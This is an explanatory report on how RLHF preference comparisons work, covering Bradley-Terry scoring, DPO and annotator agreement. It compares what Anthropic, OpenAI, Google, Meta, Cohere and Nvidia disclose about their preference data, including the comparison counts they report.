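# What AI developers disclose about their human preference data

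## What is human preference data, and what would a full account of it contain?

Human preference data are records of people's judgments about which of two or more responses to a prompt is better. The responses come from a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model first learns to predict the text in a very large body of documents. This makes it fluent, but it does not yet reliably follow instructions or refuse dangerous ones. Developers work on these behaviours in post-training, which is all the training after that first stage. The classic post-training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give the responses that people would probably prefer.

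Developers use comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, adds that it is far easier in practice to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The resulting data shape much of what the finished model does. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of the public documentation for six model families, argues that a developer's choice of objectives and data affects the result far more than the details of the optimization algorithm. If that is right, anyone who wants to know what a developer trained a model to do needs to know something about the comparisons.

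### One comparison, from prompt to training

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is an old but unusually well-documented example. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), most of the prompts came from customers who had typed them into a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, and hired workers wrote others. One of the paper's illustrative prompts is a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career.

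The model writes two responses to this prompt, A and B, which differ because the model picks each next word with some randomness. An annotator, meaning a person paid to write, compare or rate model responses, is given written instructions, reads both responses and picks A. The stored record of the prompt, the two responses and the choice is called a comparison, or preference pair. As Lambert points out, the chosen response only has to be better than the other one, and both may be wrong.

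Ouyang and colleagues showed each annotator between four and nine responses at once and asked for a ranking. A ranking of four responses yields 6 pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. These pairs overlap heavily in content. When the team shuffled them all into one dataset, the model overfitted after a single pass, so they processed all the pairs from each prompt together instead.

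The developer next uses the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. In the last stage, the language model answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The developer also subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model, mainly because the reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it learned from (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). No person judges the answers at this stage. InstructGPT's last stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so the annotators' choices reached the model only through the scores.

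### From choices to scores

The step from choices to scores usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, still treat it as the standard form. If r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

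The sigmoid function turns any score difference into a probability that A wins. Equal scores give 50%. If A scores 1 point higher, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. A lead of 2 points gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Because only the difference matters, adding ten points to every score would change no prediction, and a score of 4.2 means nothing by itself.

Training looks for scores that make the annotators' actual choices probable. For each comparison it minimizes

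loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected).

If the reward model scores A one point above B, the loss is 0.31 when the annotator chose A and 1.31 when the annotator chose B. The size of the gradient on the score gap equals the probability that the model gave to the other outcome, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Choices that the model gave a low probability therefore move the scores most, whether the annotator firmly preferred that response or clicked it by mistake.

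The formula also cannot represent a tie, or the difference between "slightly better" and "much better". OpenAI's annotators could declare ties, but according to Chalkidis the tied pairs were removed before training. Other developers collect preferences on five- or eight-point scales but, Lambert notes, often reduce them to a choice between two responses.

A developer can do without the separate reward model altogether. The method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the goal of the last RLHF stage: a high reward, minus a penalty of strength β for drift. The ideal model for that goal has a known form. Its probability for a response is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for r expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities, plus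 a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a comparison share the prompt, so the extra term cancels, and the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

loss = −log sigmoid(β log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]),

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response and π_ref the probability that the starting model gives to it. Minimizing this loss raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, with no scoring model and no reinforcement learning. It still consumes the same comparisons. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, accordingly applies almost all of his analysis of annotators' work to both methods.

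### On-policy data, AI feedback and agreement

"Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model in training. Strictly, data are on-policy when the responses come from the exact version that the next update will change. Lambert explains that people use the term more loosely for preference data, to mean comparisons between responses from the current family of models, such as a checkpoint from the previous training stage. Off-policy comparisons involve responses from other models, as in most public datasets. Models write differently, so comparisons between one model's responses may teach little about another's typical faults. Malik and colleagues found a related effect in RLHF, where results can degrade significantly when the reward model and the model in training do not share a lineage.

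On-policy data are not always better, however. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several open models on both kinds and measured the gain in win rate on a chat benchmark. Llama-3 gained 9.5 percentage points from on-policy data and 3.1 from off-policy data. Zephyr, another small open model, gained 5.6 points from on-policy data and 12.7 from off-policy data, but after one round of off-policy training it too gained far more from its own responses. They infer that a model needs diverse responses early on and high-quality ones later. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) reports that on-policy data help most in mathematics and coding, and off-policy data in open-ended tasks such as creative writing. The value of a set of comparisons thus depends on which model wrote the responses and which model will learn from them.

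In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, a ranking model labeled the data in place of human annotators, who cost more. This is AI feedback, meaning comparisons or scores that a model produces instead of a person. Typically a developer gives a model written criteria and asks it which response meets them better. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method uses a list of principles as its criteria. People write the criteria but don't judge the individual responses. The resulting record can look exactly like a human comparison, so a reader can't tell the two apart unless the developer has marked them.

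Inter-annotator agreement measures how often different annotators give the same judgment on the same item. The InstructGPT annotators agreed 72.6% of the time. Two annotators choosing at random between two options would agree half the time, so statistics such as Cohen's kappa rescale agreement so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If annotators chose between two options and picked each equally often, 72.6% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.45. Even careful annotators can be expected to disagree sometimes. If two annotators each independently have a 73% chance of preferring response A to response B, they will agree only about 61% of the time.

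How much agreement among annotators a developer should want depends on what they are asked to do. Coyne argues that high agreement is a sensible target when annotators apply the developer's standard or report on facts. There is no particular reason to expect it when they represent the views of a population.

Annotators can also agree closely while interpreting the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each annotator can be perfectly consistent, so consistency checks alone will not reveal that they have answered different questions.

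### What a full account would contain

Researchers began to propose standard documentation for datasets well before RLHF became common practice. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) took its model from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics and test results. The paper's questions cover the number of items in a dataset, how its makers sampled them, who collected them, how much the collectors were paid, and what the makers removed in cleaning. The answers should also let researchers reconstruct a dataset they cannot access, an aim directly relevant to data that companies keep private.

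Also in 2018, Bender and Friedman's *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* asked dataset makers to describe the annotators and the people who wrote the annotation guidelines, on the ground that a person's background affects how they read a text. *A Guide for Writing Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major, 2021), a later version of the scheme, added the number of annotators, measures of agreement and a note of which annotations a machine produced. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a proposal for crowdsourced data, asks for more detail about the annotation work, including the precise instructions, the platform, the pay and how individual answers became final labels.

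Two later works applied the idea to RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists disclosures and ties each to a risk. For example, it ties disclosing how annotators were selected to the risk that they are unrepresentative or malicious. Where publishing details would reveal too much, it suggests disclosing them privately to auditors. Chalkidis audited developers' documents with ten questions, seven of them about the data.

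The list below draws on these proposals and adds one item that is essential for preference data: the identity of the model that generated any machine-written text. The general schemes were developed around text written by people. The 2021 guide does cover machine-written text, but its questions concern the people behind the model's training data.

| Item | What an outsider could check with it | Where the item comes from |
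|---|---|---|
| Number of comparisons, with the number of prompts | Whether another dataset is of similar size, and whether two developers count the same thing | Gebru and colleagues |
| Origin of the prompts | Whether they cover the languages, topics and uses for which the developer offers the model | Casper and colleagues |
| Models that wrote the responses | Whether the data are on-policy for the released model | Specific to preference data |
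| Rating scale, including ties | How much of the annotators' judgment the developer discarded before training | Casper and colleagues |
| Instructions, in full | What "better" meant, and which aim took priority in a conflict | *CrowdWorkSheets* |
| Filtering rules, with the amount removed | Whether filtering changed the majority view in the data | Gebru and colleagues |
| Agreement, with the statistic used | How noisy the labels are, and how well any reward model could predict them | Bender and colleagues |
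| Number of annotators | Whether a handful of people supplied most of the judgments | Bender and colleagues |
| Recruitment and screening | Whether selection favoured people who already shared the developer's views | Casper and colleagues |
| Location of annotators | Whether they resemble the people who use the model | Bender and Friedman, as part of demographics |
| Pay | Whether it meets local wage standards, and whether it rewards speed over care | *CrowdWorkSheets* |
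| Share of labels given by AI | How far the phrase "human preference" describes the data | Bender and colleagues |

Some of these seemingly administrative items, such as the instructions to annotators, can change how the comparisons should be interpreted. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. For a potentially harmful request, annotators could therefore choose a different response from the same pair under each set of instructions. A reader who had only the comparisons could mistake this for a change in the annotators' own preferences.

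Filtering can matter just as much. Ghafouri and colleagues tested a form of quality control that removes the annotators whose answers are most inconsistent. It flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This does not show that the filtered data were worse, and the researchers favour checks of this kind. Two developers could therefore start from identical raw judgments and train towards noticeably different standards of harm, and a report that gives only the size of the final dataset would not reveal the difference in filtering.

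The rate at which annotators agree with one another also helps in judging a reward model's accuracy. In a test on InstructGPT data, reward models predicted the choices of annotators in their training group 72.4% of the time, and those of annotators outside it 69.6%. Both results would look mediocre on their own, but they are close to the 72.6% rate at which annotators agreed with one another.

Privacy limits how detailed an account should be. Details about a small group of annotators can identify individuals, so Bender and Friedman accept ranges in place of exact values. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), an audit of research papers, warns against collecting sensitive personal data just to fill in a form. The documentation proposals have changed habits less than their age might suggest. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that the documentation of public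 datasets was most complete on intended uses and least complete on collection and processing, which cover most of the items in the table.

Bender and colleagues hold that documentation should include a note wherever information is unknown or unavailable. Otherwise, a developer that filtered nothing and one that chose not to describe its filters can publish the same document.

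## What do the documents for today's leading models say?

The documents for the leading closed models, which customers can use but cannot download, share that ambiguity. Anthropic and Google confirm in a word or two that they collect human preferences. OpenAI does not mention human trainers in the data section of its card for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Where they describe their training data, none of the three companies gives the number of comparisons or explains what annotators had to look for.

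Most of these documents are system cards or model cards. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, describes system cards as reports on how companies develop, evaluate and deploy AI systems. Most of their content is about evaluation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, is more than 200 pages long. It describes training in about half of page 11 and crowd workers in one short paragraph on page 12.

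### The current wording

Anthropic comes closest to describing the work. It engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke the model into bad behaviour. The rest of the paragraph about these workers covers pay and working conditions. A separate paragraph on training data lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It also includes four sentences on how Anthropic's web crawler behaves, compared with two on the workers.

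Anthropic adds that post-training aims at the values in Claude's published constitution. Readers therefore know the standard that the finished model should meet, but not whether a worker choosing between two responses sees the constitution, a summary of it or separate instructions. InstructGPT's annotators had different priorities in different tasks, so a project's general aims are a poor guide to what its annotators did in a given task.

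The September wording is probably still current. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between the new card's training section and those of earlier cards.

Google's confirmation is shorter. One sentence in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes the whole post-training dataset, listing several types of instruction tuning data (requests paired with suitable answers), reinforcement learning data, and "human-preference data". That last phrase doesn't specify how many comparisons were used or whether they came from paid annotators or users. The card for the next version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, adds no new description and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card.

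Google published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report for Gemini 4 Argon. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz summarizes the model card's description of training as the usual variety of data sources and typical methods. If that summary is fair, the new generation came with much more safety documentation but little or no more information about training data.

Of these developers, OpenAI discloses the least about its preference data. In the data section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it trained the model on "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. It also explains that reinforcement learning teaches the model to reason before it answers. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI credits some of the model's better alignment to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning", but it does not specify there whether people, reward models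 or other language models do the grading.

OpenAI revised this card several times after publication. The change log up to September 29 lists updates to alignment and health evaluations and new appendices on other products, but no change to the data section. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, again has a section called "Model Data and Training".

Meta disclosed little about Muse Spark, the predecessor of its current Muse Wonder. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's size, architecture, and training data and methods as undisclosed. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, on the following version, is over 110 pages long and includes a section on feedback that Meta elicited from the model about its own training data.

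### What the EU summaries add

Companies that offer general-purpose models in the European Union also fill in a standard form summarizing their training content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated September 2, one day before the system card. OpenAI lists "human-generated text" in the training mixture and writes that "OpenAI and our vendors create data" to improve the model on many tasks. One example is data representing real office work, produced by experienced professionals.

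So the system card's omission does not mean that people were no longer involved. It is unclear whether the vendors' data include comparisons, because the sentence would cover professionals who wrote model answers, designed tasks, graded attempts or chose between responses.

The form makes preference data hard to see because it sorts data by source rather than by role in training. In an InstructGPT-style comparison, the customer's prompt would seem to belong under user data, the model's responses under synthetic data, and the annotator's choice under "other sources". The form has nine fields for crawled data, including the crawler's name, purpose and period of activity, but only three for other sources, and only one of those requires a description.

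The reported size is no more informative. The form offers three broad ranges for each type of content, and OpenAI ticks the highest one for text, more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A million comparisons of 1,000 tokens each would add up to one billion tokens, or less than 0.01% of such a corpus. A company could collect a hundred times as many and still tick the same box.

A company can mention preferences in the form's free-text field about other characteristics of the data. Google (2026) used this field to repeat its sentence on "human-preference data" from the Gemini 3 Pro card. OpenAI used it to describe the corpus's formats and its range of topics and languages. Meta has also completed the form for Muse Spark, in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026).

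### The documents against a full account

The table below compares what three companies say about their training data with the twelve items of a full account. For OpenAI, it combines the data section of the system card with the EU summary. It includes statements about training data in general only where they might also apply to preference data.

| Item | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro |
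|---|---|---|---|
| Any mention of human preferences | Yes, as a task for crowd workers | No | Yes, as a type of post-training data |
| Number of comparisons | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Origin of the prompts | Not stated | Some training data come from ChatGPT and Codex users; no link to comparisons | Not stated |
| Models that wrote the responses | "Other models" produced synthetic data; no names | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 produced synthetic data; no link to comparisons | Not stated |
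| Rating scale | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Instructions | Constitution published; workers' instructions not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Filtering | Deduplication and classification, for training data in general | Filters for quality, safety, personal information and illegal content, for training data in general | Nothing specific to preference data |
| Agreement | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
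| Number of annotators | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Recruitment | Through unnamed data work platforms | Unnamed vendors; some "experienced professionals" | Not stated |
| Location | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Pay | A commitment to fair compensation, with no figures | Not stated | Not stated |
| Share of labels given by AI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

No cell in the table contains a quantity. Most entries other than "not stated" describe the training data as a whole, which is so much larger than any set of comparisons that a true statement about it can be false for the comparisons. For example, developers routinely deduplicate web pages, but they might deliberately keep several comparisons on one prompt, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

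Anthropic's entries on recruitment and pay are the only ones that clearly apply to people who choose between responses. They describe the company's relationship with its suppliers. An outsider could not use them to judge the data, because two developers could hire through the same platform on the same terms and give annotators opposite instructions.

### How the wording changed

OpenAI once disclosed much more. The 2022 InstructGPT paper included the number of prompts for each training stage and how often annotators agreed. A year later, in its GPT-4 technical report, the company declined to describe how it had built the dataset or trained the model, citing competition and safety.

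By 2025, developers typically described their human preference data in a single clause. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash* mentioned "human preference and tool-use data" at the end of a sentence about instruction data. Anthropic's card for Claude 4, from the same year, listed data-labeling services and paid contractors among the sources of training data. Meta released Llama 4 that spring as an open-weight model, which anyone could download, but disclosed less about its training than it had for Llama 3. Llama 4 came with a model card and a blog post, but no long technical report like the one for Llama 3.

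Some of the clauses have since become vaguer. In June 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* still listed information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". That wording already combined three groups of people and two activities, so a reader could not tell whether trainers wrote answers or compared them. Ten weeks later, the GPT-6 Astra card kept the opening words about diverse datasets but cut the list that followed. The EU summary restores part of the list, but with "vendors" in place of trainers.

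Anthropic made a similar change to its list of data sources. The Claude 4 card listed labeling services and contractors, but the Fable 5.1 card replaces them with "public and private datasets", a phrase that could equally describe a publisher's archive. The newer card mentions the workers only in a separate paragraph, which does not connect them to any particular dataset. Google's wording has changed the least. Its lists for Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both include "human preference" data, though the later list adds reinforcement learning data and drops tool-use data.

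These edits are not reliable evidence of changes in training, because companies rewrite standard paragraphs for many reasons. OpenAI, for example, dropped a group of workers from one document but mentioned them under another name in a second document from the same week.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is an outside assessment that covers more companies than the documents above. It scores 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. The index has 100 indicators, and a company earns one point for each one it satisfies. Each indicator comes with a definition, notes on what satisfies it and an example of a sufficient answer.

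The team asked 23 companies to submit reports on their own practices. Seven of the 13 it scored did so. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI (the developer of Grok), the team gathered public information. It used AI agents to help with the search and checked each piece by hand.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
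| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents, gathered by the index team |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the companies |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies; the team's own research for six |

The average in 2025 was 40.69, but IBM raised it considerably by scoring 95, the highest result in the history of the index. The other twelve companies averaged about 36. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which all sell mainly to businesses, were the top group, averaging 78. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15, with xAI and Midjourney last at 14 each.

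Publishing a model's weights did not guarantee good documentation. IBM and AI21 Labs, which release open models, averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30. Across all companies, training data was among the least disclosed topics, along with computing power, usage and economic impact.

Thirty-four indicators cover the resources that go into a model, including 20 on data. Of these, 12 cover how the company acquired its data, three cover how it processed the data, and five cover the data's properties. The acquisition indicators now include the questions on data labor from earlier editions. For each method of acquisition, one indicator covers the top five sources, and one or two more cover further details. For example, a company that has people create new data must name the top five sources of that data to earn the first point. Another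 indicator covers the instructions it gave these workers.

These requirements match two items in the table above, recruitment and instructions, but they apply to everything that people create for training. Preference data only partly fit that category, because people usually choose between texts that a model wrote. A company could satisfy the indicator on instructions by disclosing only its guidelines for writing sample answers.

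The individual company reports show that a higher score does not always mean more information about preference data. One indicator covers which of several listed methods a company uses to acquire data. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* records that Google said it used "most of these industry methods" and quoted its model card, including the words "human preference". Google scored 0 because it had not stated which of the methods it used. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* records that Meta named public datasets, licensed data and data from its own products, and scored 1. Meta's answer contains nothing about people who judge responses, so Google's is more informative about preference data despite its lower score.

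Anthropic satisfied every indicator that OpenAI did, except those on rewards for finding flaws in AI systems and on data retention and deletion. OpenAI therefore satisfied no indicator about training data or data workers that Anthropic missed, even though OpenAI submitted its own report and Anthropic did not. This is more notable because Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports generally scored considerably higher. IBM satisfied six indicators that no other company did.

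For the 2024 edition, several companies stated for the first time that they used no human labor to create training data. The current system cards contain no such statement. It takes only a line, and without it readers can't tell whether a company used no human labor or just didn't report it.

Part of the fall in the average from 58 to 41 may come from a harder test and a different set of companies. For 2025, the team substantially revised the indicators, did its own research where companies had sent no report, and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. These changes can't explain the whole fall, though. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Among the larger companies, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2.

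The age of the scores is a bigger limitation for anyone interested in today's models. The team finished scoring before October 2025, when the relevant models were OpenAI's o3, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and IBM's Granite 3.3. The scores reflect the companies' disclosure practices at that time, and OpenAI has since cut its description of training data further.

The index also doesn't measure whether companies disclose how much preference data they used. Its indicator on data size covers all the data used to build the model, so a company can satisfy it by reporting a total that is mostly web text. Even IBM's score of 95 points doesn't show that it disclosed how many comparisons went into Granite.

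## How many comparisons do developers report, and what are they counting?

Several developers have published a figure for the human preference data behind a particular model. The largest comes from Meta, which reports more than 1.4 million comparisons in *Llama 2* (2023). Nvidia reports 10,000 items in its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). The two counts aren't directly comparable as measures of information about people's preferences, because Meta's annotators chose between two responses, whereas Nvidia's rated responses on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness.

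The other figures differ in similar ways. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) give one for InstructGPT, and Anthropic gives several for an early assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Meta's next report after Llama 2, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives percentages but no total. The remaining figures come from *Command A* (2025), which describes a model for businesses from the Canadian company Cohere, and two Nvidia reports, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025).

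| Report | Year | Published figure | Unit | Source of the judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues (InstructGPT) | 2022 | 33,207 for training; 17,887 for validation | Prompts, each with a ranking of 4 to 9 responses | Annotators |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | 2022 | About 162,000 (the sum of five figures) | Comparisons, about four per conversation | Annotators |
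| *Llama 2* | 2023 | 1,418,091; with public datasets, 2,919,326 | Comparisons | Annotators; mixed sources for the public datasets |
| *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* | 2024 | 10,000 | Items with ratings | Annotators |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 2024 | No total | Percentages of comparisons | Annotators |
| *Command A* | 2025 | About 350,000, plus about 4 million of lower quality | Samples | People and models for the smaller set; models for the larger |
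| *Nemotron-Cascade* | 2025 | 82,000 | Pairs | Annotators for about 46,000; the rest apparently synthetic |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | 2025 | No total | Names of datasets | People, plus synthetic safety data |

### From prompts to pairs

OpenAI's figure of 33,000 for InstructGPT counts prompts, which makes it look small beside Meta's. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so 33,000 prompts yield 198,000 pairs with four responses each and 1,188,000 with nine. The lower total is close to Anthropic's, and the upper one is not far below Meta's.

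Ouyang and colleagues do not give the average number of responses per prompt, so nobody can calculate the exact number of pairs. They write that the pairs outnumber the prompts by an order of magnitude. A ranking of five responses produces ten pairs, and ten pairs per prompt would put the total at about 330,000. OpenAI dropped tied pairs before training, so the true number was probably somewhat lower than the number of pairs in the rankings.

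Pairs from one ranking also contain less information than the same number of separate comparisons. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, then A must rank above C, so the third pair adds no information. A ranking of nine responses produces 36 pairs, but it contains less information than 19 independent comparisons could, because nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways and 19 two-way choices have 524,288 possible outcomes. OpenAI's loss function divides each prompt's contribution by its number of pairs, so a ranking of nine had no more weight in training than a ranking of four. For InstructGPT, the number of prompts may therefore be a better measure of size.

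### Conversations and turns

Anthropic counted choices within conversations. Crowd workers chatted with a model, saw two replies at each of the model's turns, and picked one to continue with. A conversation typically included about four comparisons, so the total of 162,000 came from roughly 40,000 conversations. Comparisons from the same conversation share an annotator and usually a topic, so they are less varied than comparisons from four unrelated requests. Lambert warns that developers who turn long conversations into many training prompts must take care not to bias the data.

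Anthropic later released data from this project, and other researchers have counted the comparisons. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) reports 160,800 pairs in the training portion. Meta, which used the data for Llama 2, lists 122,387 comparisons on helpfulness and 43,966 on harmlessness, or 166,353 in all. The 160,800 figure is the lowest partly because it excludes the test portion. Rounding alone can't explain the gap between Anthropic's own total and Meta's. The differences are small, but they concern one of the field's best-known datasets, which anyone can download and count.

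### Llama 2, batch by batch

Meta's account of Llama 2 is the most detailed of those in the table. The company collected its comparisons in 14 weekly batches and published the size of each. The table below gives four of the batches and the total. In this second table, an "example" means one response with its prompt and any earlier conversation, so every comparison contains two examples.

| Batch | Comparisons | Turns per dialogue | Tokens per example | Tokens per response |
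|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 4.4 | 547.1 | 159.3 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 3.7 | 603.9 | 163.1 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 3.7 | 723.9 | 230.2 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 4.3 | 1,008.0 | 258.9 |
| All 14 | 1,418,091 | 3.9 | 798.5 | 234.1 |

The batches grew because Meta added more annotators and the annotators became faster with practice. The last three batches supplied 45% of all the comparisons, while the first five supplied less than 10%. Meta does not give the number of conversations, but if every turn led to one comparison, an average of 3.9 turns per conversation would imply roughly 364,000 conversations.

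Meta's comparisons also changed during collection. The average example in the last batch was almost twice as long as in the first. The choices became harder because the model improved, so annotators more often had to choose between two good responses. A growing share of their answers fell into the weakest of four categories, "negligibly better" or "unsure". On Meta's helpfulness test set, the reward model for helpfulness predicted 80.7% of the choices that annotators had marked "significantly better", but only 54.7% of those in the weakest category, little better than guessing. The late comparisons were therefore the most relevant to the finished model, but on average they probably had a less clear winner.

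The larger total of 2,919,326 includes comparisons from seven public datasets. More than a million come from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where people rather than language models wrote the answers. Another 33,139 come from a synthetic dataset. The rows of Meta's table add up to 2,920,903, which is 1,577 more than the printed total.

Neither of Meta's two reward models appears to have trained on everything in that total. The helpfulness model trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons and a sample of the rest, and the safety model trained on a different mixture. Meta reports its own helpfulness and safety comparisons as a single figure, so readers can't work out the size of either training set. Meta also held back 1,000 examples from each batch for testing, which would come to about 14,000, or 1% of its own data.

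### Llama 3: percentages without a total

For Llama 3, Meta published a table with almost the same columns but replaced the number of comparisons with percentages.

| Domain | Share of comparisons | Tokens per example | Tokens in prompt | Tokens in response | Turns per dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 81.99% | 1,000.4 | 36.4 | 271.2 | 4.1 |
| Coding | 6.93% | 1,621.0 | 113.8 | 462.9 | 3.2 |
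| Reasoning and tools | 5.89% | 707.7 | 46.6 | 129.9 | 1.6 |
| Multilingual | 5.19% | 1,299.4 | 77.1 | 420.9 | 1.8 |
| All domains | 100% | 1,041.6 | 44.5 | 284.0 | 3.8 |

For Llama 3, Meta collected almost 12 general English comparisons for every one on coding. Coding made up 7% of the comparisons but about 11% of the text, calculated by multiplying each category's share by its average length. Prompts were on average 42% longer than for Llama 2, and responses 21% longer, which Meta takes as a sign that it trained Llama 3 on more complex tasks.

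The total, however, can't be recovered from the table, because every column contains a share or an average, and these could be the same for 100,000 comparisons as for 10 million. The size of the total matters most for the small domains. Meta's multilingual work on Llama 3 focused on seven languages besides English. If the multilingual comparisons were spread evenly over those seven, a total of 100,000 across all domains would mean about 740 per language, and a total of 10 million would mean about 74,000. A few hundred comparisons could come from a handful of people, and nothing in the table rules this out for Hindi or Thai.

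The number of conversations is also unclear. The overall average of 3.8 turns matches the four domain averages weighted by their shares of comparisons. This suggests that each conversation was counted once for every comparison it produced, giving longer conversations more weight. If so, the typical conversation was shorter than 3.8 turns, and dividing the total number of comparisons by 3.8 would not give the number of conversations, even if that total were known.

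Meta's annotators sometimes improved the response they had chosen, which produced a ranking of three, with the edited response first, then the chosen one, then the rejected one. A ranking of three contains three pairs instead of one, but Meta says only that "a portion" of the data has this form. Meta also trained only on choices that annotators had marked as "better" or "significantly better", the top two of four levels. It describes the table as covering data "used for Llama 3 alignment", but it is unclear whether the percentages include the discarded comparisons.

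Even if Meta had published a total, it would have needed explanation, because different training stages used different amounts of data. In each of six rounds of post-training, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data collected up to then, but used only the latest batches for DPO.

### Human and machine labels in one figure

The largest figure from 2025 is a poor guide to how many judgments people made. Cohere trained the reward model for Command A in two stages. The first used about 4 million "lower quality" samples, which a group of reward models had relabeled. The second used about 350,000 high-quality samples. Some of their labels reflect the strength of human preferences, some come from groups of models, and the rest are fixed values for "gold-standard" data.

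Cohere does not break down the 350,000 by type of label. The number of human comparisons could also be higher than 350,000, because Cohere moved samples to the first stage when the models' labels conflicted with the annotators'. Some samples that annotators judged therefore appear to be in the set of 4 million, with labels from models.

Cohere's total of 350,000 also includes gold-standard tied pairs. Cohere gave these pairs a target probability of 0.5, which teaches the reward model to score both responses equally. Anthropic left ties out of its dataset, along with all other choices at the weakest level of preference.

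Nvidia's figure of 82,000 pairs for Nemotron-Cascade is easier to break down by source. It includes about 10,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, the public dataset Nvidia built for Nemotron-4 340B, and 36,000 from its successor, HelpSteer3. The remaining 36,000 or so are apparently pairs that Nvidia generated by having a stronger model write bad responses and a weaker one write good ones. If so, people judged at most 56% of the pairs. Some preference data includes no human judgments, since DeepSeek had a model label preference pairs for R1.

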